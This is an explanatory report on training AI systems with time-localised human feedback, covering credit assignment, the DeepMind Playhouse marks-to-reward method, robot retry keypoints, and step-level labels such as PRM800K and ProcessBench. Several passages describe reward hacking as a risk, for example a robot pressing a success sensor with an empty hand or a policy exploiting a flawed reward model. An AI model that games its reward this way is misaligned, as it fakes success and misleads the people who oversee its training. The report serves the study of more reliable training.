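# Marking the critical moment: time-localised human feedback in training AI systems

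## What does it mean to mark the critical moment?

Time-localised human feedback is a way of training AI systems in which a person marks the moment when an attempt at a task went right or wrong. The more common practice is to judge the whole attempt, for example by saying that an answer was correct, that a robot failed, or that one essay is better than another. Researchers use localised feedback with language models, where people check written reasoning line by line, in reinforcement learning, where a trainer gives an agent positive or negative feedback as it acts, and in robotics, where a supervisor takes over the controls when a robot is going wrong.

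### Episodes, rewards and blame

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses the next action or, for a language model, the next piece of text. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, made up of numbered steps. In the standard formulation, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step $t$ to the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

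$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives twelve steps from now counts as about 0.89.

In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward down, so trainers collect human labels and fit a reward model to them. The reward model then scores the policy's behaviour, and those scores serve as the reward during training.

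Two difficulties, credit assignment and reward hacking, recur throughout the rest of this report. Credit assignment means working out which actions in an episode deserve praise or blame for its result. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work. Credit assignment is hard because results often arrive long after the actions that caused them, which makes good luck difficult to tell from good judgement. Reward hacking means earning a high training reward without doing what the designers meant it to measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the agent exploits a bug or omission in its environment, but describes the boundary as fuzzy.

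### Three labels for one dropped cup

A robot has 20 steps to carry a cup across a room. At step 8 its grip slips, and the cup ends up on the floor. What feedback can a person who watches the episode give to the training process?

The simplest label is a single verdict on the whole episode, such as "failure". Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, studied learning from this signal alone. Their motivating example is a robot that folds clothes. Anyone can check whether the pile is properly folded, but it is unclear how much each arm movement contributed. They proved that if the verdicts follow a particular statistical model, the learner's average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate. Their guarantee is weaker than the best one for learners that see a reward at every step,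 and part of the difference grows with the length of the episode.

A comparison asks the person to watch a second episode, in which the cup arrives safely, and to say which is better. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, describes the usual way of fitting a reward model to such choices, most often on short segments rather than complete episodes. If $R(A)$ is the total of the model's scores over all the steps of $A$, the predicted probability that the person prefers $B$ is

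$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Only the totals enter this formula. Suppose one reward model subtracts ten points at step 8, another subtracts ten points at step 15, and a third subtracts half a point at each of the 20 steps. All three give the episode with the dropped cup the same total, so a single comparison cannot distinguish between them. Locating the fault requires many comparisons between episodes that differ in other ways.

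A mark is a label that an annotator attaches to one step. The timing error is the distance between the step the annotator meant to mark and the step they actually marked. For example, if an annotator means to mark a mistake at step 8 but reacts late and marks step 10, the timing error is two steps.

These labels are less distinct than the example suggests. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats how much behaviour a label covers as a spectrum, from a single state through segments and episodes to an agent's behaviour in general. Researchers can also combine labels, as in Karalus's experiments, where simulated annotators chose between two segments and flagged the steps that mattered to the choice.

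### How much a mark can add

The AI company Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* likens learning from final results to playing chess without a coach. A player learns who won, once per game, and has to guess which moves decided it. Information theory puts a number on the difference. A yes/no verdict carries at most 1 bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and it carries less when the result is predictable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *bits per sample*, uses the standard formula for a system that succeeds with probability $p$:

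$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If a robot delivers the cup half the time, each success-or-failure verdict provides one bit of information. If it succeeds 90% of the time, each verdict provides an average of 0.47 bits. Longer episodes do not raise the one-bit maximum. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that common reinforcement-learning methods absorb on the order of one bit per episode, even when the episode is text thousands of words long.

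Someone who marks the cup episode chooses one of the 20 steps or "no error", so the mark carries at most $\log_2 21$, or about 4.4 bits. It reaches that limit only if all 21 answers are equally likely, which means the robot drops the cup in 20 episodes out of 21, equally often at every step. If the robot succeeds half the time and its errors are spread evenly, the mark carries $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 20$, or about 3.2 bits. At a 90% success rate it carries 0.9 bits, still roughly double what the verdict provides. The extra information comes entirely from the failures, so a mark adds least where the policy is already good.

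The limit also assumes accurate marks, and annotators often disagree about where a mark belongs. If a mark is equally likely to fall on any of the five steps centred on the true one, it narrows the fault only to five candidates. This loses about 2.3 of the 4.3 bits needed to locate a fault among 20 steps. If every mark instead comes exactly two steps late, almost no information is lost, but the trainer must know about the delay and subtract two steps to avoid blaming the wrong one.

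The size of an answer also doesn't indicate what it is about. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) includes a rating from 1 to 10 among its feedback types. Such a rating of a whole episode could carry up to 3.3 bits, more than the mark in the half-and-half case, but it would reveal nothing about when the grip slipped. A mark provides the kind of information that credit assignment lacks.

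Richer answers take longer to give, but fewer may be needed. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off on a much simpler task, judging whether words are positive or negative. By their estimates, a plain label takes a person 4.4 seconds, while picking the most positive or most negative of four words and labelling it takes 6.5 seconds and provides up to 3 bits of information. With simulated annotators, their system needed 1,310 plain labels or 468 richer answers to reach 75% accuracy. At those speeds, the plain labels would take a person about 95 minutes and the richer answers about 51.

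A person can take in four words at a glance, though, but has to search through a long episode. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts find the step responsible for the failure in each of 184 runs by teams of language-model agents. The work took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run. Verdicts on such runs often take no human time, because an automatic test can supply them, as *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out. The advantage of marks per hour of human effort is therefore much less certain than the comparison of 4.4 bits with 1 suggests.

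### Which moment is the critical one?

The slip at step 8 seems the obvious thing to mark. A fuller account of the same episode offers other candidates.

| Moment | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 3 | The robot takes a needless detour around a chair, which does no harm |
| Decisive error | 8 | The grip slips |
| Visible symptom | 9 | The cup begins to tilt |
| Start of recovery | 12 | The robot begins to tighten its fingers, too weakly |
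| Takeover | 15 | A supervisor seizes the controls, too late to save the cup |

The annotator's mark on step 10 matches none of them. It is a late mark of the slip, but someone who saw only the number 10 could equally take it for a late mark of the tilt. Unless the instructions specify which moment to mark, nobody can tell how large the timing error is.

The first error is the earliest wrong step, whether or not it caused the failure, and often it did not. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents built on models mostly from 2025, and found that 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Someone who marks first errors will therefore mark many steps that did not affect the outcome. This may suit a trainer who wants work without errors throughout, but it is a poor guide to why episodes fail.

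The decisive error is the step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. It is harder to identify because it depends on how the episode would have gone without the mistake. Zhang and colleagues define it by imagining that one mistaken action is replaced with a correct one, while everything before it stays the same and the actions after it are adjusted to fit. If the episode would then succeed, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes pass this test, they choose the earliest.

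The result depends heavily on how much of the run is corrected. If every later action is corrected too, removing the detour at step 3 also removes the slip and saves the cup, so the decisive error is simply the first error. In *ReCast* (2026), the system itself continues from the corrected step. The robot then avoids the detour but probably still slips at step 8, so the detour does not count as decisive. This version seems closer to what people mean by "decisive", but its result depends partly on chance, because a policy that acts partly at random may slip in one re-run and not in the next.

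Other work looks for the step where the fatal error entered. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* targets the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for the failure, and the labelling instructions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) warn against choosing a later step that merely repeats or amplifies an earlier mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared this point of entry with the human-labelled decisive step in 88 of the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues had labelled. The two coincided in 40 runs, and the point of entry came earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it came earlier, this was usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the false assumption that the agent acted on at the decisive step. A language model placed the points of entry, and people have not systematically checked its labels, so the exact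 split is provisional, but the model would have to have made many mistakes for the difference to disappear.

The visible symptom is the moment when an observer can first notice that something has gone wrong. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the final symptom of a failure may be only a downstream consequence of the decisive step. In the 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point after which no run recovered at about step 12, and the first outward sign at about step 16. In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into a project's folder. The command failed silently, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23. An annotator who marked that message immediately would still have been 21 steps late.

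The last two moments in the table are not faults. At the start of recovery, the policy begins to do the right thing, so a mark there is a reason for praise. A trainer who read it as blame would discourage the behaviour that rescues episodes. A takeover marks the supervisor's decision to step in, which may come well after the error, as it does here, or before any error if the supervisor sees trouble coming.

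Whether marks are worth collecting depends largely on whether they reduce reward hacking and how timing errors affect the learned reward. Suppose a pressure sensor on the far table is used to detect whether the cup has arrived, and the robot learns to press the sensor with an empty hand. The attempt is automatically scored as a success. A person watching can overrule that score, and marking the press also gives the reward model information about which action earned the false success. But an annotator who misses the trick will not mark it, and a reward model trained on marks is another imperfect measure that the policy can exploit. Timing errors can attach the mark to the wrong action. If the mark is on step 10, two steps after the robot's grip failed, the training data attributes the failure to whatever the robot was doing at that step, which may have been just holding on.

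## How can marks on a recording be turned into a reward?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every action, including the many that nobody marked. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2022) described a way to turn marks into such a reward and tried it on a very large set of marks. Their agents acted in a simulated 3D environment called the Playhouse, where a "setter" gave instructions or asked questions and a "solver" responded. For instance, a setter might ask the solver to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. The agents had already learned to play the solver by imitating recordings of people (behavioural cloning), and the researchers hoped to use the marks to improve them further.

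### What the raters marked

Raters watched recordings of five-minute episodes from the solver's viewpoint, with the dialogue alongside, and moved the mouse to scrub back and forth. They were told to place a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or made progress towards completing one, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom, progress included picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. Mistakes included picking up some other object, wandering into a different room and knocking things over. Raters also marked each thing the solver said, positively if it was correct and relevant and negatively if not.

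They placed 14 marks on an average episode, and 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes in total. Most episodes had only one rater.

Under these instructions, raters mark every sign of progress and every clear mistake, not just one decisive error, so one episode can have many critical moments. Scrubbing also gives raters an advantage over someone who watches live, because a rater who first notices the cup on the floor can go back and mark the slip.

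### Comparing two moments of one episode

Many earlier reward models learned from comparisons between two attempts. The DeepMind team decided against this because two open-ended episodes had different rooms, instructions and conversations, so a rater could not compare them meaningfully. Starting both attempts from the same situation would help, but this is difficult with a physical robot, and long interactions diverge anyway.

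They instead compared moments within a single episode. If a rater placed a mark between two moments, the team assumed the rater preferred the later moment if the mark was positive and the earlier one if it was negative. They called the method Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry, after the Bradley-Terry formula used earlier to compare the two cup episodes.

The reward model is a neural network that takes in everything the solver has seen and heard up to step $t$ and outputs one number, the utility $U_t$, which estimates how well the episode has gone so far. During training, the program takes pairs of moments $t_1 < t_2$ from the same episode and uses the marks between them to choose a loss (the quantity that training minimises).

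| Marks between the two moments | Loss | Effect on the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\ln \sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})$ | Later moment rises above the earlier one |
| Only negative | $-\ln \sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2})$ | Later moment falls below the earlier one |
| None | $C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2$ | The two moments move together |
| Both signs | None; the program skips the pair | None |

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in utility into a probability, and the constant $C$ sets how much the unmarked pairs count. For a pair with a positive mark in between, the loss is 0.69 if the two utilities are equal, 0.13 if the later one is two points higher, and 2.13 if it is two points lower.

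Suppose the robot picks up the cup at step 4, which the rater marks as progress, and loses its grip at step 8, which the rater marks as a mistake. The utility should rise between steps 2 and 6, because only the positive mark lies between them. It should fall between steps 6 and 10 and stay level between steps 10 and 18. Steps 2 and 10 have both marks between them, so that pair contributes nothing. The utility that fits all this rises at step 4, falls at step 8, and is level everywhere else.

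On its own, the positive mark only requires the moments after step 4 to score higher than the moments before it, so a utility that climbed steadily from step 1 to step 7 would satisfy it. The squared penalty on unmarked pairs confines the rise to step 4. If the rater clicks late, the penalty confines the rise to the wrong step.

How tall is each stair? The raters never said, since they had only two kinds of mark, and Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every mark as equally important. The heights come out of the loss. Consider a kind of moment that raters mark as progress a fraction $p$ of the time and as a mistake otherwise. For pairs that span only that moment, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$, where $d$ is the rise in utility, which gives

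$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With 90% positive marks the rise is 2.2, and with 99% it is 4.6. If some raters leave the moment unmarked, the squared penalty makes the rise smaller. The size of the rise therefore reflects how consistently raters call something progress, not how much it matters. Picking up the right duck could earn more than putting it on the shelf, just because raters agree more that it is progress.

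### The reward is the change in utility

Once the team had trained the utility model, the reward followed in one line. The reward for a step is the amount by which the utility changes:

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, these rewards add up to

$$(U_1 - U_0) + (U_2 - U_1) + \dots + (U_T - U_{T-1}) = U_T - U_0$$

Every intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so only the final utility minus the initial utility remains (a telescoping sum). The main advantage is that an agent gains nothing extra by undoing its progress and then redoing it. If lifting the cup raises the utility by 2 and putting it back lowers it by 2, a robot that lifts the cup, puts it back and lifts it again receives $2 - 2 + 2 = 2$, the same as if it had lifted the cup once.

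A reward that counts only progress can leave an agent going round in loops. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to reach a goal in small grid worlds. One version of the reward gave a bonus for moving closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task, and they went round in loops in almost every test episode. When the reward used the same measure of distance but also penalised moving away, 17 of 20 agents learned the task at least partly. A trainer who turned positive marks into reward but ignored negative ones would risk the same problem.

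The idea of rewarding differences is much older than the DeepMind study. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can add a reward equal to the difference in some "potential" between two states without changing which policy is best. I think it would be a mistake to rely on this theorem to support the DeepMind reward, because it shows that the best policy for an existing task reward stays the same, and the Playhouse had no other reward. Reinforcement learning pushed the agent towards a high final utility, and the theorem would not correct the utility model if it was wrong about what a good ending looks like.

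The protection against loops also depends on the utility falling by as much as it rose, which the loss doesn't guarantee. The network takes in the whole history, not just the current scene, so it can score the second lift of a cup higher than the first. And because the program skips pairs with marks of both signs between them, no term in the loss compares the moment before the lift with the moment after the robot puts the cup back. Suppose raters call lifting the cup progress 95% of the time, but call putting it back a mistake only 80% of the time. By the formula above, the utility rises by 2.94 and falls by 1.39, so each cycle leaves it about 1.6 points higher. The sum still telescopes, but the final utility now grows with the number of cycles. Abramson and colleagues describe no agent that exploited this.

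### Short-sighted agents

Discounting changes the sum. The DeepMind team used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.96$, and the discounted rewards add up to

$$(1-\gamma)\left(U_1 + \gamma U_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} U_{T-1}\right) + \gamma^{T-1} U_T - U_0$$

The weights on $U_1$ to $U_T$ add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the utilities the agent passes through, minus its starting utility. The agent does best by reaching a high utility early and staying there. *World Potential Model* (2026) gives an example in which one robot holds its progress at 1, 1, 1 over three steps, while another goes 1, 0, 1. Without discounting, both earn the same total because the lapse and the recovery cancel. With discounting, the steady robot earns $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ more, which is about 0.04 when $\gamma$ is 0.96.

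That small preference for steadiness can keep a robot from making a useful detour. At $\gamma = 0.96$, half of the weight falls on the next 17 steps. Suppose a robot has to put the cup down to open a door. Its utility drops by 1 while it deals with the door, then settles 2 points above where it began. If the door takes 20 steps, the detour is worth making. If it takes 27 steps or more, the robot gets more discounted reward by standing still, even with a perfectly accurate utility model.

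Abramson and colleagues warned that raters can also cause short-sightedness, because people find it easier to judge what is happening now than what it will lead to. If raters misjudge the intermediate steps, the reward model may miss long-term consequences, and the agent may avoid an action that raters have often marked as a setback even when it is the only way to the goal. Abramson and colleagues see collecting judgements over longer stretches of behaviour as the obvious remedy, but this would make feedback scarcer and lose some of the precision that makes marks attractive.

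### What the DeepMind agents achieved

Training against live people would have been too slow, so the team recreated the starting scene of a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's instructions while the agent acted freely. A replayed setter cannot answer a clarifying question, which limited what the agent could learn about conversation. The agent also kept learning to imitate human recordings throughout reinforcement learning.

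In live five-minute sessions, people judged the resulting agent successful 89% of the time, which was 93% of the rate for humans in the same role (the paper also gives this figure as 92%). On an automatically scored test of placing one object next to another, the agent succeeded about twice as often as one trained by imitation alone. Gains were larger for movement than for answering questions. The team also tried repeating the process for a single task, building towers. They collected marks on the first trained agent's behaviour and trained again, after which the agent scored better than humans.

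The researchers also tried using the marks more directly. They trained a network to predict at every time step whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none, and gave the agent a reward of 1, −1 or 0 accordingly. This agent beat imitation but did significantly worse than the one trained on changes in utility. The paper doesn't establish why. One plausible reason is that the direct model has to predict the exact step of each click, whereas two moments well to either side of a click stay in the same order if the click shifts slightly. Another is that the direct model's rewards don't necessarily cancel when the agent undoes something and does it again.

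These results show that marks can improve an agent beyond what imitation achieves. It is unclear whether they do so better than whole-episode verdicts, because the team did not also train a reward model on verdicts of the same recordings.

### Marks as explanations

Later researchers still had people mark moments but changed what the mark means. Karalus's annotators mark the steps that led them to choose one segment over another, without saying whether those steps were good or bad. The training program calculates how sensitive the predicted reward is to small changes in the state and action at each step. It adds a penalty when the sensitive steps differ from the marked ones, and another to keep the number of sensitive steps small.

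This places credit less directly than the DeepMind method does, because a reward model can be highly sensitive at a step and still give it a reward near zero. With 700 comparisons in each of three simulated walking and running tasks, and an annotator that made no errors, the flags gave a clear gain only in Hopper. Agents trained with and without them eventually reached the same performance. The flags sped up learning in some of the tests with simulated human errors. But a program chose the flags by analysing an already trained policy, and a person might flag different steps.

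### Marks on the start of a correction

Robot demonstrations are full of fumbles, where the operator misses a block, for example, then backs up and tries again. A common way of scoring these recordings assumes that progress increases steadily with time, so the fumbles count as progress. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, corrected this with one mark per retry. The mark, which they call a retry keypoint, shows when the correction starts, rather than when the error began or the recovery was complete.

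Their value model, which estimates how far along the task is, learns from comparisons between moments in the same recording, much as the DeepMind utility did. The value should fall over roughly the two seconds before the keypoint and rise over the two seconds after it. Pairs of moments close to the keypoint are given more weight. Away from any retry, the model learns that value increases with time. Because the value is lowest at the keypoint, where recovery starts, the corrective actions that follow are rewarded for raising it rather than penalised.

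Three annotators needed an average of 43 seconds per recording. When they marked the same retries independently, their keypoints differed by an average of 0.19 seconds, compared with 0.51 seconds for when things started to go wrong and 0.66 seconds for when the recovery was complete. This is encouraging, but the definition makes the job easier by excluding long detours with the wrong object, collisions with the environment, failed corrections and irreversible failures. The dropped cup would have no keypoint, because the robot tightened its fingers too weakly to save it. The 0.19-second average also doesn't measure disagreement about whether a retry took place.

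Qin and colleagues used the values to decide how much each stretch of a demonstration should count in imitation learning. Across four tasks with a real robot arm, the resulting policies succeeded in 80% of 80 trials, compared with 62.5% for policies weighted by a value model without retry marks and 41.25% for ordinary imitation. They also tried using the keypoints more directly, by writing a dip into the target values around each retry and training the model to reproduce those values. On new recordings, this model scored the moments before a retry above the retry itself in 49% of cases, against 74% for the model trained on comparisons. This result and the weaker performance of DeepMind's direct model suggest that marks work better for ranking moments than as numbers to predict, although the two direct models were quite different. Qin and colleagues have not yet tested their values as a reward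 for reinforcement learning.

### How much progress does a mistake undo?

A negative mark records that something was lost, but not how much. In *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), annotators label each interval of a recording as progressing, regressing or stagnant, and a model adds up its predictions of these labels into a progress curve. The stagnant label is useful because a stretch without marks in the DeepMind data could mean either that nothing important happened or that the rater missed something, and the squared penalty treated both the same way. Mao and colleagues weighted demonstrations by the changes in the progress curve and reached 99.4% success at folding towels. But the three labels still treat every regression as the same size.

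*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule to set the size of the reward from annotators' marks, which show where each subtask ends and which intervals went badly or lost ground. If a robot assembling a model aeroplane has finished six of nine subtasks and half of the seventh, its progress is 6.5/9. If it then drops the screw it was inserting, progress falls to 6/9, because only the current subtask starts again. In a trial with 12 annotators and 100 recordings, marking took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes when annotators assigned progress scores themselves. Reviewers accepted 90% of the marks and 76% of the scores without revision. Acceptance meant that the annotator had followed the protocol, so these rates don't show whether subtasks should get equal credit. Equal credit could be misleading, because losing a screw may delay the assembly by a few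 seconds or ruin it.

### Penalties that recovery does not refund

A telescoping reward gives back all the lost credit when the robot recovers. This protects well against loops, but, discounting aside, a clumsy success receives as much reward as a clean one. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added a separate penalty for failures. Its dataset contains 124,354 robot episodes, 29,500 of which have structured records of what went wrong. Each record gives the time interval of a failure, its type (such as a slipping grasp), the task condition it left unmet and whether the robot recovered.

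Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash drafted these records, and people reviewed samples and corrected the ones that automatic checks flagged. Two human annotators agreed 92.5% of the time, while Gemini's labels matched the final human reference 82.2% of the time. The 82.2% figure compares sets of failure categories, so it doesn't measure how accurately Gemini placed the failures in time.

A reward model trained on the records estimates the robot's progress $A_k$ after each block of 50 actions, along with the probability $S$ that the finished episode succeeded. The reward is

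$$r_k = (A_k - A_{k-1}) + d_k S - p_k^{\text{type}} - d_k\, p_k^{\text{outcome}}$$

where $d_k$ is 1 at the end of the episode and 0 before it. The first part telescopes like the DeepMind reward. The two penalties, for the type of failure and for conditions still unmet at the end, do not. The model must be confident of a failure type for two blocks in a row before the robot pays for it, and the robot pays for each type only once per episode. Together the penalties can never exceed 0.15, while a complete success earns up to 2. Without such a limit, a robot might learn that the safest way to avoid penalties is to do nothing.

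In simulation, policies trained with this reward succeeded in 50.6% of test episodes, averaged over five tasks. Policies trained only on the simulator's success-or-failure signal reached 40.8%, and those trained on a learned reward for progress and success, without failure records, reached 40.0%. All of them started from a policy that succeeded 38.0% of the time. This is closer to the comparison that the DeepMind study lacked, and the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of 500 test scenes. But reinforcement learning results can vary a good deal between training runs, and the published settings list only one random seed for policy training. The reward is also much coarser in time than the records it is based on. The robot can receive it at only eight points in an episode of at most 400 actions, and waiting for a second confident prediction delays the penalty for a slip by another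 50 actions.

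## Why do annotators of step-by-step reasoning stop at the first error?

People who check written reasoning usually read a solution from the top, judge each step, and stop at the first wrong one. They therefore place only one negative mark, whereas the raters who watched the Playhouse recordings marked every clear mistake they saw. Researchers use the term process supervision for labelling individual steps, and outcome supervision for labelling only whether the final answer is right. They use the step labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a new solution.

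Suppose a language model is asked how far a train goes in four hours if it covers 150 km in two and a half hours. It finds the speed, 60 km/h, in three correct steps. At step 4 it multiplies 4 by 60 and gets 260 instead of 240, and at step 5 it concludes that the train goes 260 km. The annotator marks step 4 as wrong and moves on to the next solution without labelling step 5.

### Reasons for stopping

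The convention owes much to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), an OpenAI study comparing process and outcome supervision. If a solution is correct, both kinds of label give the same information. If it is wrong, both show that it contains a mistake, and the process label also shows where the first one is. Labelling later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret.

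Another reason to stop at the first error is that locating it adds almost no work. When annotators can't look up the answer, they have to check every step to establish that a solution is correct, so judging the solution already involves finding its first mistake. This argument is weaker for the problems that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used, because a program could check the final answers and outcome labels needed no human time. They expected such easy checks to be unavailable in more complex domains.

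Labels on steps after the first error are also ambiguous. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that these steps can follow valid rules while working from a wrong value. Step 5 of the train solution accurately reports the result of step 4, but the distance is wrong, so two careful annotators could label the step differently.

Only this ambiguity is an objection to later labels themselves. Someone who just wants the best possible reward model doesn't need to keep process supervision's advantage small, and might be willing to pay for more labels per solution.

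### The label as a position

A first-error label is a single number. For a solution with $T$ steps, it is a position $j$ from 1 to $T$, or $T+1$ if there is no error. Let $q_t$ be the reward model's estimate of the probability that step $t$ is correct. In the formulation that Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, set out, the probability that the first error is at step $j$ is

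$$P(j) = (1-q_j)\prod_{t<j} q_t \quad (j \le T), \qquad P(T+1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

In words, every step before $j$ has to be right and step $j$ has to be wrong. A reward model might score the train solution as follows.

| Step | Content | $q_t$ | Probability that the first error is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed is distance divided by time | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | The speed is 150 ÷ 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
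| 3 | That makes 60 km/h | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 4 × 60 = 260 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 5 | The train goes 260 km | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| None | | | 0.15 |

The probability that the first error is at step 4 is $0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.67$. The six probabilities add up to 1. Training raises the probability of the position the annotator chose, here step 4, so the loss is $-\ln 0.67 = 0.40$. Reducing this loss raises $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ and lowers $q_4$. Since $q_5$ is not in the product, the reward model learns nothing about step 5 from this solution.

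The last row is also the score for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues defined that score as the probability that every step is correct, which they computed as the product of the step probabilities:

$$0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.20 \times 0.90 = 0.15$$

Because the labels end at the first error, every labelled step follows only correct steps, and $q_t$ can be read as the probability that step $t$ is correct given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying probabilities usually requires the events to be independent, which errors in a chain of reasoning are not, but multiplying these conditional probabilities is valid without independence.

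Multiplying the step probabilities penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each score 0.82, and twenty score 0.67. Using the lowest step probability instead avoids this, but the choice made little difference in the OpenAI experiments, where all the versions the team tried scored between 77.4% and 78.2% on the main test.

### PRM800K and what it showed

The dataset behind these experiments, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 per solution. The problems come from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. Labellers called a step positive if it was correct and moved towards the answer, and neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress. They called every other step negative. Labellers could therefore mark a step negative because it was unreasonable,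 even if it wasn't false, so the "first error" in PRM800K is slightly broader than the first false statement.

At first, the team let labellers continue past bad steps. Labellers judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were negative. This often led to long runs of neutral steps that were sensible but made no progress, or to negative steps that needed constant supervision. The team dropped the procedure after collecting about 5% of the data. From then on, labellers saw complete solutions, and the task ended at the first negative step.

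The team also favoured showing annotators "convincing wrong answers", solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that reached a wrong final answer. The model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer.

To test the finished process reward model, the team had the generator write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 unseen MATH problems and kept the solution the reward model scored highest. That solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model's choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

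Those figures don't isolate the benefit of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the outcome-supervised one had about ten times as many. For a controlled comparison, the team trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Some small models learned from step labels up to the first error. Others learned from the large model's label for the whole solution, or from an automatic check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large model's whole-solution labels came second, ahead of the answer check, presumably because an answer check also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

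This is good evidence that knowing where the error is helps, but the labels came from a model rather than people, and the comparison controlled for the number of solutions but not the cost of labelling them. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues (2022) found little difference on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the study's smaller amount of step-level data.

Using the same simulated set-up, the team estimated that choosing convincing wrong answers makes each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. They got this figure by comparing the slopes of two fitted lines. They also tried retraining the selection model as labels came in, but the process became unstable and brought no improvement.

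The study kept the generator fixed and used the reward model only to choose among existing solutions. It did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. The 78.2% therefore measures how well the reward model picks out good solutions. A policy trained against the reward model's scores would be rewarded for finding wrong steps that score as correct, and the experiments did not test how reliable the scores would remain under such training.

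### Scoring the location itself

A reward model can choose good solutions without finding the errors in bad ones. ProcessBench tests error-finding directly. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions, written by 12 language models, to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts marked the earliest error in each solution, if there was one. A system under test has to name the same step or conclude that there is no error, and it gets no credit for naming a nearby step.

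The score combines the accuracy $a_{\text{err}}$ on solutions with an error and the accuracy $a_{\text{cor}}$ on solutions without one, using the harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{cor}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{cor}}}$$

A system that approves every solution gets 100% on the correct solutions, 0% on the faulty ones, and an $F_1$ of 0. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model, came close to this on the hardest subset, where it scored 73.0% on the correct solutions and 14.2% on the faulty ones. The ordinary average of those two scores is 43.6, but its $F_1$ was 23.8.

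In the 2024 tests, a reward model that the ProcessBench team trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5 over the four subsets. Math-Shepherd, which had learned from automatic step labels, averaged only 31.5. General language models asked to find the error often scored higher than both. GPT-4o reached 61.9, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini reached 87.9.

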